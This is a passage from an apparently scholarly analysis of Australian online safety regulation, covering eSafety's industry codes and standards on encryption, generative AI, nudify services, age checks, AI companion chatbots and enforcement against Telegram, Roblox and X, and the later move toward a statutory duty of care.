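The November draft instead required every messaging service to detect known material where this was "technically feasible", and listed matters to consider, including whether the cost was reasonable given the risk. A company that could not comply had to take "appropriate alternative action" and, if eSafety asked, explain why it could not comply. eSafety gave the example of an encrypted service checking usernames and the content of user reports, which it can read.

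eSafety stated in the fact sheet that it did not expect companies to build weaknesses into their encryption. But the draft standard had no explicit protection for encryption, and the fact sheet added that detection might become feasible for encrypted services as the technology developed. This worried the critics for good reason. An app can compare a photograph with a database on the sender's phone before encrypting it, and opponents of such scanning say that it defeats the purpose of encryption even if it works perfectly. Under a test of feasibility, that objection would have carried little weight.

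eSafety opened its public consultation on 20 November 2023, emailed 201 organisations and people, and held two roundtables in December, one for industry and one for civil society groups and academics. The deadline was 21 December, but eSafety granted extensions. Communications Alliance's *Submission to the Office of the eSafety Commissioner* (2024), from an association that had helped write both refused codes, is dated 25 January.

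eSafety received 51 written submissions covering both drafts and identified about 200 separate issues in them. It also asked providers what compliance would cost them, and they did not say.

Privacy and digital rights groups generally supported direct regulation of illegal material, according to eSafety's account of the consultation. Their main objection was that the draft did not explicitly exclude encrypted services from the detection duties. Large technology companies, their associations and some individuals raised similar concerns. The privacy groups also pointed out that the feasibility condition applied only to detecting known material. The duty to "disrupt and deter" abuse had no equivalent exception, so it still applied to companies that could not detect known material. Several companies shared this concern.

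Child-safety and human rights groups wanted the clause tightened, arguing that the feasibility condition, with its reference to cost, could leave platforms with little responsibility to put children's safety first. They also asked eSafety to require "genuine" development programmes, so that a token effort would not satisfy a company's duty to invest in detection. They objected that some protections stopped at age 16, although international law treats everyone under 18 as a child.

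In June eSafety deleted its definition of technical feasibility, which left the words with their ordinary meaning, and added further exceptions. A company does not have to use a detection system if:

- doing so is not reasonably practicable
- it would introduce a systemic weakness or vulnerability into the service
- the service is end-to-end encrypted, and the system would build in a new way to decrypt messages or make the encryption less effective.

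The term "systemic weakness" was already in Australian law, in a 2018 Act on official access to encrypted communications. eSafety said it included the encryption wording because of feedback that encrypted services needed to be mentioned explicitly. The same exceptions apply to file storage.

On this clause, the technology companies and privacy groups got most of what they wanted. eSafety widened the exceptions that the child-safety groups had asked it to narrow, though it said that cost or a company's business model alone would not make detection impracticable.

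The result is still stricter than industry's exemption. An encrypted service that relies on an exception must take alternative action, and eSafety can require it to report how far it could not comply and why. eSafety's summary of the changes listed the encryption exceptions only under the detection duties. For the duty to disrupt and deter, it told companies to consider whether a measure was proportionate to the risk. An encrypted messaging service may therefore still have to act on what it can learn without reading messages, for example by blocking a new account when another service has given a credible warning about the person opening it.

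### Generative AI services and model distributors

eSafety's final reasons for refusing the internet services code concerned file storage, not generative AI. eSafety still added generative AI to the standard, as one of several issues it had identified after the refusal. An association whose code is refused over one clause can therefore lose control of much more than that clause.

The standard's strictest AI duties apply to "high impact generative AI" services. These services let people produce material with a machine learning model and could generate explicit pornography or material the classification scheme would refuse to classify. A service is excluded if its controls reduce that risk to an "immaterial" level. eSafety added this exclusion after the consultation, and it gives companies a good reason to build the controls.

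Services in the category must have systems that deter and disrupt the creation of child sexual exploitation material. They must prevent their AI features from producing it, and automatically detect child sexual abuse material in the model's output. They must also detect known material, enforce their terms of use, run a development programme, and staff their safety work properly.

A separate category, "model distribution platforms" (called "machine learning model platform services" in the draft), covers websites where users upload models for others to download. These platforms must have and enforce terms of use against illegal material, including for the models they host, take steps to disrupt and deter abuse, and give users a way to report it. An image that someone makes at home with a downloaded model generally does not count as part of the platform, so the duties mainly concern the models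 themselves.

Large companies and industry associations called the draft's duties on model platforms disproportionate and infeasible, and eSafety removed five of them, including the development programme and the duty to assess safety in the design of the service. The draft also required each platform to report how many of its models could foreseeably generate child abuse or pro-terror material. According to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024), companies said they could not identify such models. Platforms now report only how many models they have found in breach of their terms, so a platform that looks less carefully will report a smaller number.

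Companies that develop models and supply them to other businesses did best, because eSafety placed them in the lowest risk tier and removed the duties written specifically for them. They must still give eSafety certain information on request, and warn it before a change that makes a service significantly more likely to generate the most restricted material. eSafety said it was limiting their duties while the market developed and the government considered wider AI regulation. Some companies had asked it to wait for that regulation before covering generative AI at all. eSafety declined, and kept most of the duties on consumer services, where the risk of abuse was most direct.

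### Parliament's veto and the route to a penalty

A standard differs from a code in two legal respects. First, a standard is legislation made by the Commissioner, so either House of Parliament can cancel it by disallowing it. Parliament cannot disallow a registered code, even though a code can bind companies that had no part in writing it.

eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content* gave the disallowance period as 15 days. Only days on which Parliament sits count, however, so it took almost five months. Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021* records that the period for the internet services standard ended on 18 November 2024 and that the standard survived. This did not delay the rules, because companies already had six months to prepare.

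The other difference is in enforcement. When a company breaches a code, eSafety must first direct it to comply, and can seek a penalty only if the company then disobeys. Section 146 of the Act requires companies to comply with a standard from the start, so eSafety can go straight to court or choose a milder step. eSafety's *Registration of the Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2024) lists formal warnings, infringement notices, enforceable undertakings, injunctions and civil penalties.

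The maximum penalty is the same under a code or a standard. eSafety put it at A$49.5 million in September 2025, an amount it elsewhere described as "per breach", and at A$54.6 million in July 2026. The practical advantage of a code is that a company can correct a breach after receiving a direction without paying a penalty.

### Twenty months or thirty-two

Both standards took effect on 22 December 2024. Under the commencement clause, they began six months after the day following registration, and eSafety registered them on 21 June. eSafety's fact sheet on the messaging standard gives the same date, after a correction on 26 June. The Australian Government's ministerial statement *eSafety Commissioner's enforcement action against Telegram* said in July 2026 that the codes and standards had taken effect a year earlier, which is wrong for both standards.

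| | First five codes | Search engine code | Two standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety asks for codes | 11 April 2022 | 11 April 2022 | 11 April 2022 |
| eSafety registers the rules | 16 June 2023 | 12 September 2023 | 21 June 2024 |
| Rules take effect | 16 December 2023 | March 2024 | 22 December 2024 |
| Time from request to effect | About 20 months | About 23 months | About 32 months |

Refusal therefore delayed the rules by about a year. eSafety took almost six months to produce its drafts and another seven to consult on and revise them, although it had hoped to register the messaging standard in April 2024. The final six months are not part of this delay, since the codes had the same preparation time. The codes also missed the dates Parliament had set.

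During the extra year, Australians had no enforceable code or standard on illegal material for messaging and file storage services, which were among those where such material was a particular concern. eSafety acknowledged in its impact analysis that registering the refused codes would have given people some more protection and probably reduced harm somewhat, but that was not enough to meet the Act's test.

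Companies that disliked the detection duties gained another year without them, the kind of benefit from holding out that Langbein and Kerwin described. But they then faced stricter rules and could be penalised without first being directed to comply, so the delay may not have been worth it to them.

Services already operating in December 2024 had up to six months to complete any assessment of their own risk that the internet services standard required. eSafety took its first enforcement action in August 2025, about 40 months after it asked for the codes.

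### Enforcement up to late 2026

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, its public list, contains four actions under the two standards up to 6 November 2026. It also contains three under the later codes on age-restricted material, but none under the six codes on illegal material that industry wrote and eSafety accepted in 2023. Messaging services and AI image tools may simply have been more urgent, or eSafety may have preferred rules it could enforce directly.

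| Date | Service | Rules | eSafety's step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | OmeTV | Messaging standard | Formal warning | Apple and Google removed the app from their Australian stores |
| 2 September 2025 | Unnamed "nudify" provider | Internet services standard | Formal warning | Withdrew from Australia; services later returned under new owners |
| May 2026 | Unnamed "nudify" service | Age-restriction code | Direction to comply | It and two associated services withdrew |
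| June 2026 | Another "nudify" service | Age-restriction code | Direction to comply | Company agreed to comply |
| 29 July 2026 | Telegram | Messaging standard | Federal Court case | Undecided |
| 19 August 2026 | Roblox | Messaging standard | Undertaking | Roblox promised changes |

The remaining entry, from 6 November 2026, concerns an unnamed communication service. eSafety found that the service had not carried out risk assessments or provided information about its risks, both of which an age-restriction code required.

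OmeTV is an app that connects strangers, both adults and children, by video. eSafety found that it lacked required safety features and had breached its duties to communicate with eSafety and refer unresolved complaints. The Portuguese company behind it "entirely failed to engage", Julie Inman Grant said in Education Today's *Deletion of Video Roulette App*. eSafety had also written to Apple and Google to remind them of their duties under the industry-written app store code, and they removed the app in October 2025. The code helped where a warning under eSafety's own standard had not, but Australians could still reach the service through a web browser, as The Daily Aus' *OmeTV removed from app stores over child grooming concerns* noted.

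#### "Nudify" services

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude image. eSafety first took action against one run by a British company, whose sites had about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Schoolchildren had used the sites to make images of their classmates, and the company advertised a "schoolgirl" option.

In its *Formal Warning* (2025), eSafety found that the company had failed to prevent its AI from generating child sexual exploitation material and had no adequate system for detecting abuse material in the results. These failures breached the AI duties that eSafety had added when it replaced industry's code. By November 2025 the company had blocked Australians from three services.

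The success was partial. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reported in 2026 that the services had come back under new owners, with age checks. These checks may keep children from using the services, but an adult can still upload a child's photograph. The internet services standard requires providers to prevent the resulting image regardless of who requests it, so age checks alone would not meet the standard.

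In its 2026 actions, eSafety used the codes' slower route, which requires it to issue a direction first. In May it directed a service with 50,000 Australian visits a month to introduce age checks within 14 days. That service and two others withdrew, so the extra step did little harm in that case. By eSafety's count, the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had by then either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The government has since gone further than the standards. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, a 2026 Act lets eSafety issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used mainly to make fake nudes.

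eSafety also obtained a change from Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, without formal action. Australians had downloaded models from it and used them to make abuse material, some of it depicting real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms so that people who upload models must take steps to prevent this use. If it fails to enforce those terms, eSafety can act against it under the standard.

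#### Telegram and Roblox

eSafety's case against the messaging service Telegram is its first in the Federal Court under these codes and standards. After a year-long investigation, eSafety alleged that Telegram had left videos of terrorist executions online for up to three weeks after Australians reported them. It also alleged that footage of the Christchurch and Buffalo mass shootings had stayed up for almost three months. The standard requires services to detect known material such as this footage.

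Telegram rejected the allegations and said it would contest them (Pal, 2026, *Australia begins legal action against Telegram over alleged pro-terror material*, Reuters). By November, the court had decided only procedural questions. It banned the publication of some identities and confidential information for ten years (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*). Much of the case concerns publicly posted material, so it may not test the encryption exceptions.

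Roblox, a games platform popular with children, gave its undertaking three weeks after eSafety sued Telegram. It promised to stop adults from contacting children under 16 without a parent's consent, make those children's accounts private by default, and provide reporting tools that are easy to find and use. The first two promises follow the standard's age limit of 16, which child-safety groups had objected to in 2023. No court had yet imposed a penalty under either standard.

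### X and the limits of a standard

eSafety suffered its clearest legal defeat over which companies the messaging standard covers. In November 2023 it had promised that no company would have to follow more than one code or standard for the same service, and its draft used the service's main functionality to decide which. After deleting that test, eSafety took the view that the messaging standard could apply to a social media service that also let people exchange messages, and would then displace the social media code. Documents that eSafety (2025) released show that it expected some services to move from the code to the standard in December 2024.

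In August 2026, X won a Federal Court declaration that the standard did not apply to its platform. Both sides agreed that X was a social media service, but eSafety argued that it could also be a "relevant electronic service". According to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026), the court held that the Act puts each service in a single category. It noted that the Act favours industry codes over standards and limits the Commissioner's power to make a standard, and that overlapping categories could leave companies with conflicting duties. The court answered eSafety's concern that companies would choose whichever category suited them by saying that the Act determines the category.

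X therefore remains under the social media code that industry wrote and eSafety accepted in 2023, and eSafety must direct it to comply before seeking a penalty for a breach. Telegram's public channels can reach unlimited audiences, much as a social network does, so the ruling might also matter if Telegram argues that it belongs in the social media category.

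## Australia's age-restriction codes: threatened refusal and what industry added

Ten days after registering its two standards in June 2024, eSafety asked industry to draft another set of codes to keep children away from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages self-harm. In April 2025 Julie Inman Grant warned the associations that none of their eight drafts was good enough to register. By September she had registered nine codes, and eSafety did not have to write any standards.

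### Material that adults can legally see

Most of the material the codes cover is class 2, which adults can legally see. It has been rated R18+ or X18+ under the national classification scheme, or would be. The codes also cover class 1C, pornography showing specific fetish practices, which is refused classification under the scheme.

R18+ is a broad rating that can apply to a serious film about suicide or drug dependency. According to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), which uses the codes' original name, the regulator encouraged industry to concentrate the heaviest duties on a few kinds of material with growing evidence of harm: pornography, high-impact violence, and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Several measures also cover simulated gambling.

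eSafety sent its notices on 1 July 2024 to five associations, the same ones as in 2022 without BSA | The Software Alliance. The notices listed only two matters. Industry had to protect children from the material, and it had to give all users information and tools to limit their own exposure.

On the same day, eSafety published a position paper, *Development of Phase 2 Industry Codes under the Online Safety Act* (2024), with lessons from the first round and specific measures for industry to consider. Many of those measures relied on "age assurance", which means finding out how old a user is by methods such as verifying a document, estimating age from a face, or inferring it from how somebody uses an account.

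### Eight drafts, none good enough

The paper set 3 October 2024 as the target date for first drafts and 19 December as the due date for final ones. After eSafety commented on early versions, the associations consulted the public from 22 October to 22 November and invited more than 250 organisations and people to comment.

Late that November, Parliament passed a separate law to stop children under 16 from having accounts on certain social media platforms. The associations asked for more time to take it into account, and eSafety granted several extensions. They submitted seven codes on 28 February 2025 and the last, for app stores, on 27 March.

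On 20 April Inman Grant gave her preliminary view that the codes would not provide appropriate community safeguards, the main test for registration. She gave the associations a final deadline of 20 May to submit new versions, which they met.

On 27 June she registered the codes for search engines, hosting companies and internet service providers. She asked the associations to clarify some provisions in the other codes and strengthen others. eSafety announced that she would "move to developing mandatory standards" if the results did not satisfy her. The associations returned their final drafts on 4 July, and she registered the remaining six codes on 9 September.

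Industry ended up with nine codes because it split the one for social media in two. Many social networks also let people send private messages, as do the messaging services covered by a separate code. One social media code covers "core features" such as posting, and the other applies the messaging code's requirements to a network's messaging features. Industry seems to have added the extra code in the May versions. In internal messages from late June, which eSafety later released, one employee wrote that "we got an extra Code in the last round".

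The split has been useful since X won its court case over the earlier messaging standard, because the second social media code applies directly to a network's messages.

### What changed, and what eSafety had suggested already

The April warning clearly had some effect, since the search, hosting and internet provider codes failed in April and passed in June. But eSafety's official history, *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, does not list the clauses that the associations rewrote in those three codes. The best-documented changes concern AI chatbots.

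Much of the rest can be traced to the position paper. The table compares eSafety's later summary of the measures it suggested in July 2024 with what the registered codes require.

| eSafety's suggestion | Registered codes |
|---|---|
| Age checks on search engines | Only for people logged in to an account |
| Age checks on social media | Only where the service allows pornography or self-harm material |
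| Age checks in app stores | Before anyone downloads or buys an app rated 18+ |
| Age checks on pornography sites | Required |
| Services that ban adult material must act on it, including by detecting and removing it | Social networks that ban pornography or self-harm material must detect and remove it |
| Blur or filter images by default where nobody has checked the user's age | Search engines blur pornography and high-impact violence for people who are not logged in |
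| Optional safety tools for adults | Adults logged in to a search engine can choose the same blurring |

Industry followed the outline closely but narrowed some of the age checks. eSafety had asked for checks "appropriate and proportionate to risk", so the narrower checks may still have met its request. Because the suggestions came nine months before the warning, some of these measures may have been in the drafts from the beginning.

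The hosting code also reflects earlier arguments by requiring companies to take proportionate action against customers who break their policies, a kind of duty that eSafety had to ask for in February 2023.

The codes limit which age checks companies can use. The common provisions, or head terms, list examples such as matching photo identification, estimating age from a face, checking a credit card and asking a parent. Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that a user's own statement of age is not enough by itself. Companies must consider how accurate and fair a method is, and whether its effect on privacy is proportionate.

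### AI companion chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship, such as a friendship or romance. Inman Grant said school nurses had told eSafety of children as young as ten spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, sometimes in sexual conversations. These reports were anecdotal, but the services were popular. According to eSafety, Character.AI, one of the best known, reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025.

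The associations' first drafts did not deal with the harms from AI companions. eSafety said in a submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), that industry addressed these harms only after the Commissioner raised concerns. In her preliminary views in April, she asked for further commitments, "particularly about chatbots".

By June the drafts had measures for companion chatbots, but eSafety objected that these did not extend to companions built into messaging apps or social networks. Such companions come under a different code from most stand-alone AI services, which fall under the code for designated internet services, the category for websites and apps. A company could have offered much the same chatbot under lighter rules by putting it inside a social network.

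The associations had indicated in June that they would make some of the changes eSafety wanted. After they returned the drafts on 4 July, eSafety registered codes with chatbot duties for all three kinds of service. The duties work as follows:

1. A company that adds a companion chatbot must assess the risk that children will use it to generate pornography, self-harm material or high-impact violence.
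2. If the risk is high, the company must introduce appropriate age checks.
3. If the risk is lower, it must have systems that prevent the chatbot from generating the material.

The company can check a person's age when they log in or when they try to reach the restricted material. The rules apply to text as well as images, so they cover sexually explicit conversations. eSafety says companion services must also provide crisis and mental health information.

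eSafety had got generative AI into the 2023 search engine code in much the same way. The account of what the first age-restriction drafts left out comes from eSafety, which has an interest in showing its own influence. But the dates support it, and the request was specific enough to compare with the result.

The request was also easier to accept than the duty to search stored files, which industry had rejected in 2023. By June 2025 the associations had accepted chatbot duties for stand-alone services, and eSafety was asking them to extend those duties to two more codes.

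The Act limits codes of this kind to regulating material, so a chatbot that keeps a ten-year-old talking for five hours a day probably does not breach the chatbot rules if the conversation contains nothing sexual or violent. Each company also assesses its own risk, as under the codes on illegal material.

### The search code before the Senate

The search engine code caused the most public argument. The Senate Environment and Communications References Committee's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025) counted 25 measures in it. The controversial one gave search companies until 27 June 2026 to introduce age checks for logged-in users. If a company's systems indicate that an account holder is probably a child, the company must apply its strictest safety settings. People can still search without an age check if they don't log in.

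On 27 August 2025, two months after eSafety registered the code, the Senate voted to hold an inquiry into it and into the ban on accounts for under-16s. The Greens had proposed the inquiry, and their senator David Shoebridge called the two measures together "a national age verification system" (Australian Greens, *Greens Establish Senate Inquiry into Social Media Age Ban*, 2025).

Privacy was the main objection, and the Senate Environment and Communications References Committee's report, *Issues regarding the implementation of age assurance measures*, has a chapter on the evidence. Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, argued that any system that makes people prove their age invades their privacy, and that this one would give more personal data to companies with a poor record. Bloom-Ed, which represents sex educators, pointed out that adults would also be affected, since a company has to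 assess everyone to find the children.

eSafety's own research gives the critics some support. It surveyed 16- to 18-year-olds about age checks for online pornography, and 63% were concerned about privacy and data security. A majority, 59%, thought pornography sites should use age checks, but only 33% wanted them on search engines.

eSafety answered that the code builds on what companies already do. Google, for example, already filters results automatically when its systems indicate that a user may be under 18. That makes the code look less intrusive, at least for Google's users, but it also means that the age check may add little protection for them.

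Critics also expected children to avoid the check by logging out. DIGI, the industry association that led the drafting of the search code, replied that several protections apply to everyone. Search engines must blur pornographic and very violent images by default for users who are not logged in. They must also keep such material out of results when people are searching for something else, and give crisis information to anyone who searches for self-harm material. These measures will do more to prevent accidental exposure, which is a large part of the problem, than to stop a teenager who is looking for the material. In eSafety's research, 40% of the young people who came across pornography unintentionally first saw it while searching for something else, visiting a gaming site or checking a social media feed.

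Sex educators and the Australian Human Rights Commission feared that automatic filters would hide sexual health information, especially from LGBTQIA+ young people. Labor Senators on the committee replied that genuine health information is not class 2 material. They are correct about the law, but a filter can still hide it by mistake. The code requires search companies to improve how their tools assess context. It gives users no way to challenge a wrong age check, though the Human Rights Commission wanted one.

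The committee found that many of these concerns "remain unresolved" and could undermine the measures' purpose. It was particularly worried that search and social media companies had not explained which age checks they would use. Its conclusions are in Senate Environment and Communications References Committee's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, the final chapter of the November 2025 report. The committee made four recommendations:

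- delay the under-16 account ban until 10 June 2026
- legislate a "digital duty of care", which would require platforms to prevent harm
- prohibit platforms from exploiting children's data
- run an education programme about the ban and online safety.

None of the committee's recommendations would have changed the search code, which stayed as it was. The committee also wrote that age checks under the code would begin in a month, although companies had until the following June. Four of its six members, two from Labor and two from the Coalition, signed dissenting reports against its recommendation to delay the ban. The Australian Government (2026) merely noted that recommendation, since the ban was already in force when it replied in March. It agreed to the duty of care and agreed in principle to the other two recommendations.

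### Rules that Parliament did not vote on

Another complaint was that the search code became law without a vote in either House of Parliament, even though it affects almost everyone in Australia who uses a search engine. eSafety confirmed in July 2025 that neither House had the chance to disallow it.

The Administrative Review Tribunal can review eSafety's decision to refuse a code, but not a decision to register one. An association can therefore ask the tribunal to reconsider a refusal, but a member of the public who thinks a registered code goes too far cannot ask it to review the registration.

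eSafety's reply was that the law makes industry the author. It told the Senate committee that Parliament wanted codes "drafted by industry, for industry", and that it has no power to write a code or amend one. It also said that the Act requires it to ask industry for a code first. The title page of AMTA, Australian Telecommunications Alliance, DIGI and IGEA's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) even assigns the copyright to the associations.

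This accurately describes who holds the drafting power but understates eSafety's influence on the text. The regulator set the two matters, suggested measures and got the chatbot duties extended by threatening to impose a standard. In a May 2026 statement, eSafety (2026) quoted Inman Grant as saying both that eSafety "was able to ensure" that the codes required nudify services to keep children out and that industry "themselves drafted" the codes.

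The reply also does not answer the democratic objection, because voters elect neither the associations nor the Commissioner. When a threat of refusal succeeds, the result is a code instead of a standard, so Parliament loses its chance to reject the rules.

Some critics worried instead that industry had too much control. Rys Farthing, an expert on children's rights policy, told the committee that "when you hand industry the pen", you do not necessarily get the strongest safety and privacy protections.

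### Compliance since March 2026

The three codes registered in June 2025 took effect on 27 December, and the other six on 9 March 2026. Some duties started later. Search companies had until June 2026 to introduce age checks, and app stores until 9 September.

eSafety lists three enforcement actions under these codes up to November 2026. It directed one nudify service to comply in May and another in June. Both had broken the same two clauses, which require age checks before people generate restricted material with AI and before they view pornography. In the May case, eSafety had contacted the company, based in Argentina, soon after the codes took effect and received no answer. If a company ignores a direction, eSafety can seek a penalty in court or order search engines to stop listing the site.

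The November case was against an unnamed communication service that had skipped its risk assessments. These assessments matter across the codes because a service's duties often depend on the risk level it gives itself, so a company that skips them may never find out which rules apply to it.

None of the three actions involves a large search engine, app store or social network. Those companies may be complying, especially since eSafety has said the codes adopt good practice already used by major services. It is also early to judge the app stores, whose age checks became compulsory only in September.

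eSafety has used a separate power to question AI companion companies. In October 2025, after it had registered the codes but before the chatbot rules took effect, it sent legal notices to four of them asking how they protected children. Some had improved their age checks by March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026) records that the company behind Character.AI had made, or planned, changes that included age checks and limits on open-ended chat. Another company, Chai, reported restricting free access to its companions and redirecting some harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research* (2026).

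The codes may have encouraged these changes, but the notices may have too, since companies that failed to answer them risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Digital Watch's *Australian regulator warns AI companions expose children to serious online risks* noted that some of the companies also had no staff dedicated to moderation.

The public evidence so far is mostly about what companies have promised or put in place, and much less about whether children see less harmful material. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that Inman Grant acknowledged the general problem in November 2026, arguing that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work and that regulators need to examine the systems themselves.

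### Did the threat work, or did eSafety settle?

The power of refusal arguably worked here as it should. Industry submitted eight inadequate drafts, the regulator threatened to write standards itself, and industry improved the drafts until the regulator could register them. The associations had good reason to believe the threat, since eSafety had written two standards only a year before. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, Inman Grant called the result evidence that co-regulation "can be successful".

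Threatening to refuse the codes was also faster than refusing them would have been. The last six codes took effect about 20 months after eSafety asked for them, and the first five codes on illegal material had taken about as long. The earlier standards took effect almost 19 months after eSafety refused the codes they replaced. At that pace, a refusal in June 2025 would have produced rules in about January 2027, ten months after the last six codes took effect.

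On a less flattering reading, eSafety accepted weaker rules than it would have written. Ordinary messaging services do not have to check anyone's age, and neither do social networks that ban pornography. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says that on a service like Facebook "there will be no change". In *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes*, DIGI's Jennifer Duxbury called the codes' registration "a major milestone". eSafety can go straight to court under a standard, but not under a code.

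eSafety also had reasons to avoid another refusal. A standard on age checks would have gone before a Senate that had just voted to investigate the search code, and senators could have disallowed it. The internal messages show that, before the May drafts arrived, staff were planning a "decision to register" to coincide with Inman Grant's speech at the National Press Club in June. That might suggest that they expected the codes to pass, but it could simply be shorthand for deciding whether to register them. She held back six of the nine codes in June, so she had evidently not decided to accept whatever industry sent.

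On chatbots, the evidence suggests that the threat worked. eSafety identified a specific gap, said the alternative was a standard, and got duties for the services that industry had left out. The argument that eSafety settled for too little is stronger for search and messaging, where the codes leave many children without an age check. Even there, eSafety's 2024 suggestions were not much stricter than the final codes, and it had relaxed parts of its earlier standards after consultation. A standard might have been easier to enforce without requiring much more of companies.

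## Australia's move away from industry-drafted codes

In November 2023, while eSafety was consulting on standards to replace the two codes it had rejected, the Australian government announced an early review of the Online Safety Act. It appointed Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of the national competition and consumer regulator, who finished her report in October 2024. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a law based on her main recommendation, a general duty on online companies to keep their services safe. The government's September draft of that law would also have abolished the industry codes and standards.

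### Why Rickard wanted eSafety to "hold the pen"

Rickard (2024) proposed a "duty of care" in the *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*. The duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. She compared it to workplace safety law, which requires employers to address dangers before anyone gets hurt.

Her ninth recommendation was that eSafety should write mandatory codes on how to comply with parts of the duty. eSafety would produce the first draft and then consult industry, academics, civil society and other regulators. Either House of Parliament could disallow these codes, which it cannot do with industry codes.

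Her reasons for taking the drafting away from industry were practical. She expected eSafety to finish a code sooner, and pointed out that the associations would save time and resources. In making this case, she did not argue that industry had written weak rules or mention the refusals of 2023.

eSafety's record gives only modest support to the argument about speed. Its standards took almost 13 months from refusal to registration, while industry's first five codes took about 14 months from eSafety's formal request, and so did the last of the age-restriction codes. Regulator drafting would save the most time in cases like the messaging code, where industry's attempt fails and the regulator has to take over.

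Rickard also wanted the codes to give no "safe harbour", so a company that followed a code could still face action for breaching the wider duty. She did not want to discourage companies from adopting better protections that emerged after eSafety had written a code. A company worried that a new method might breach the code could ask eSafety to approve it.

Under her proposal, eSafety could enforce the duty even where no code existed. If eSafety refused codes, as it did in 2023, the duty would still be enforceable against services while it wrote replacements.

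Rickard's larger criticism was that the codes could cover too little. They deal with illegal and age-restricted material, but she was also worried about harmful contact between users and the design of services, including addictive features. She concluded that the existing approach had helped many people but could not cope with the scale of the problem. The phrase she heard most often in her consultations was "whack a mole", meaning the removal of harmful posts one at a time.

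She did not want to waste the work already done, so she encouraged eSafety and industry to finish the age-restriction codes. She also suggested that companies' risk assessments could draw on the factors in industry's social media code. She acknowledged that her proposal might leave eSafety with more codes than it could keep up to date.

### Reset Australia's poll and comparison

Campaigners argued that industry drafting produces weaker rules, a claim Rickard had not made. Reset Australia, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, made this argument in *Co-regulation fails young people* (2022), a report available on the website of the children's charity ChildFund.

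In December 2022 the polling company YouGov asked 1,508 Australians who should write online safety and children's privacy codes. Only 21% of adults said they trusted the social media industry to write its own. For online safety, 73% preferred that eSafety write the code, and 76% preferred that the Information Commissioner, Australia's privacy regulator, write any children's privacy code. Among teenagers, 14% trusted social media companies to write the rules.

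The poll suggests that most Australians would have welcomed rules written by the regulator instead of industry. It cannot show that a regulator would write better rules, and general distrust of the industry probably explains part of the result. Edelman's 2024 survey, which Rickard cited, found social media the least trusted of 17 business sectors. YouGov also conducted its poll before eSafety had ruled on any draft, so respondents had not yet seen a regulator reject and replace an industry draft.

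As further evidence, Reset Australia compared industry's draft codes with codes that regulators had written in other countries. The regulators' codes required maximum privacy settings for everyone under 18, while industry's draft required them only up to age 16. Industry's draft would also have let companies collect children's precise location data.

This is more direct evidence than the poll, but Reset Australia chose the examples and compared an unapproved draft with finished rules. The age limit is also weak evidence that it matters who drafts the rules, since eSafety's own messaging standard stopped at 16 too.

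### From the regulator to the minister

The government had committed to a duty of care before it replied to Rickard in full. It consulted on a model for the duty between November 2025 and January 2026, according to a government reply to a Senate committee.

In its *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, dated 14 April 2026, the Australian Government promised to implement or consider 64 of Rickard's 67 recommendations. It supported the duty of care outright but supported recommendation 9 only "in principle", a label it used when it accepted a proposal's aim but wanted to consider the proposal further or thought there were better ways to achieve the aim. Rickard had named eSafety as the author of the detailed rules, but the response referred to "rules made by Government".

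The Australian Government's consultation paper *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (May 2026) made the move away from industry-drafted codes explicit. The communications minister, or eSafety at the minister's direction, would make the binding rules. These rules could add new kinds of harm, set requirements for complying with the duty, and exempt some services. Either House of Parliament could disallow the rules.

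One democratic argument for having a minister make the rules is that voters can punish a minister for a bad rule more easily than they can punish a commissioner or a trade association. But Rickard saw a practical problem with relying on a minister. She decided against making the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of things companies should do, legally enforceable, partly because the minister would have to keep updating the list as new harms appeared. A general duty reduces that problem because it applies even where the minister has made no rule, but companies could still wait a long time for detailed rules.

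The opposition had different objections, complaining in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the September draft left the minister with too much power and had inadequate safeguards for free speech and journalism.

### What the September draft would have replaced

The Australian Government published its draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) on 8 September and took comments for two weeks. The bill would require anyone responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Companies would have to assess their risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could create new risks, then take effective measures to deal with them.

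Companies would still assess their own risk, as they do under the codes, but the duty of care would apply whatever the result. The duty would also apply to every category of service, so disputes like X's over which category it belongs to would matter less. eSafety could seek a penalty for a breach without first directing the company to comply.

Companies would also have to manage design features such as endless feeds and recommendation systems, which the codes largely leave out because they focus on classified material. The minister could add features to the list, perhaps including those that keep children talking to chatbots for hours.

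The draft divided the power to make detailed rules between the minister and eSafety. The minister could add to the lists of harmful material and design features, exempt services, and require companies to give users certain controls. Before using any of these powers except the one over user controls, the minister had to seek and consider eSafety's advice, but did not have to follow it. eSafety could make binding rules about risk assessments and complaints processes. It could only publish guidelines on how to meet the duty as a whole, whereas Rickard had recommended mandatory codes.

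| | Who writes the binding detail | Parliament's check |
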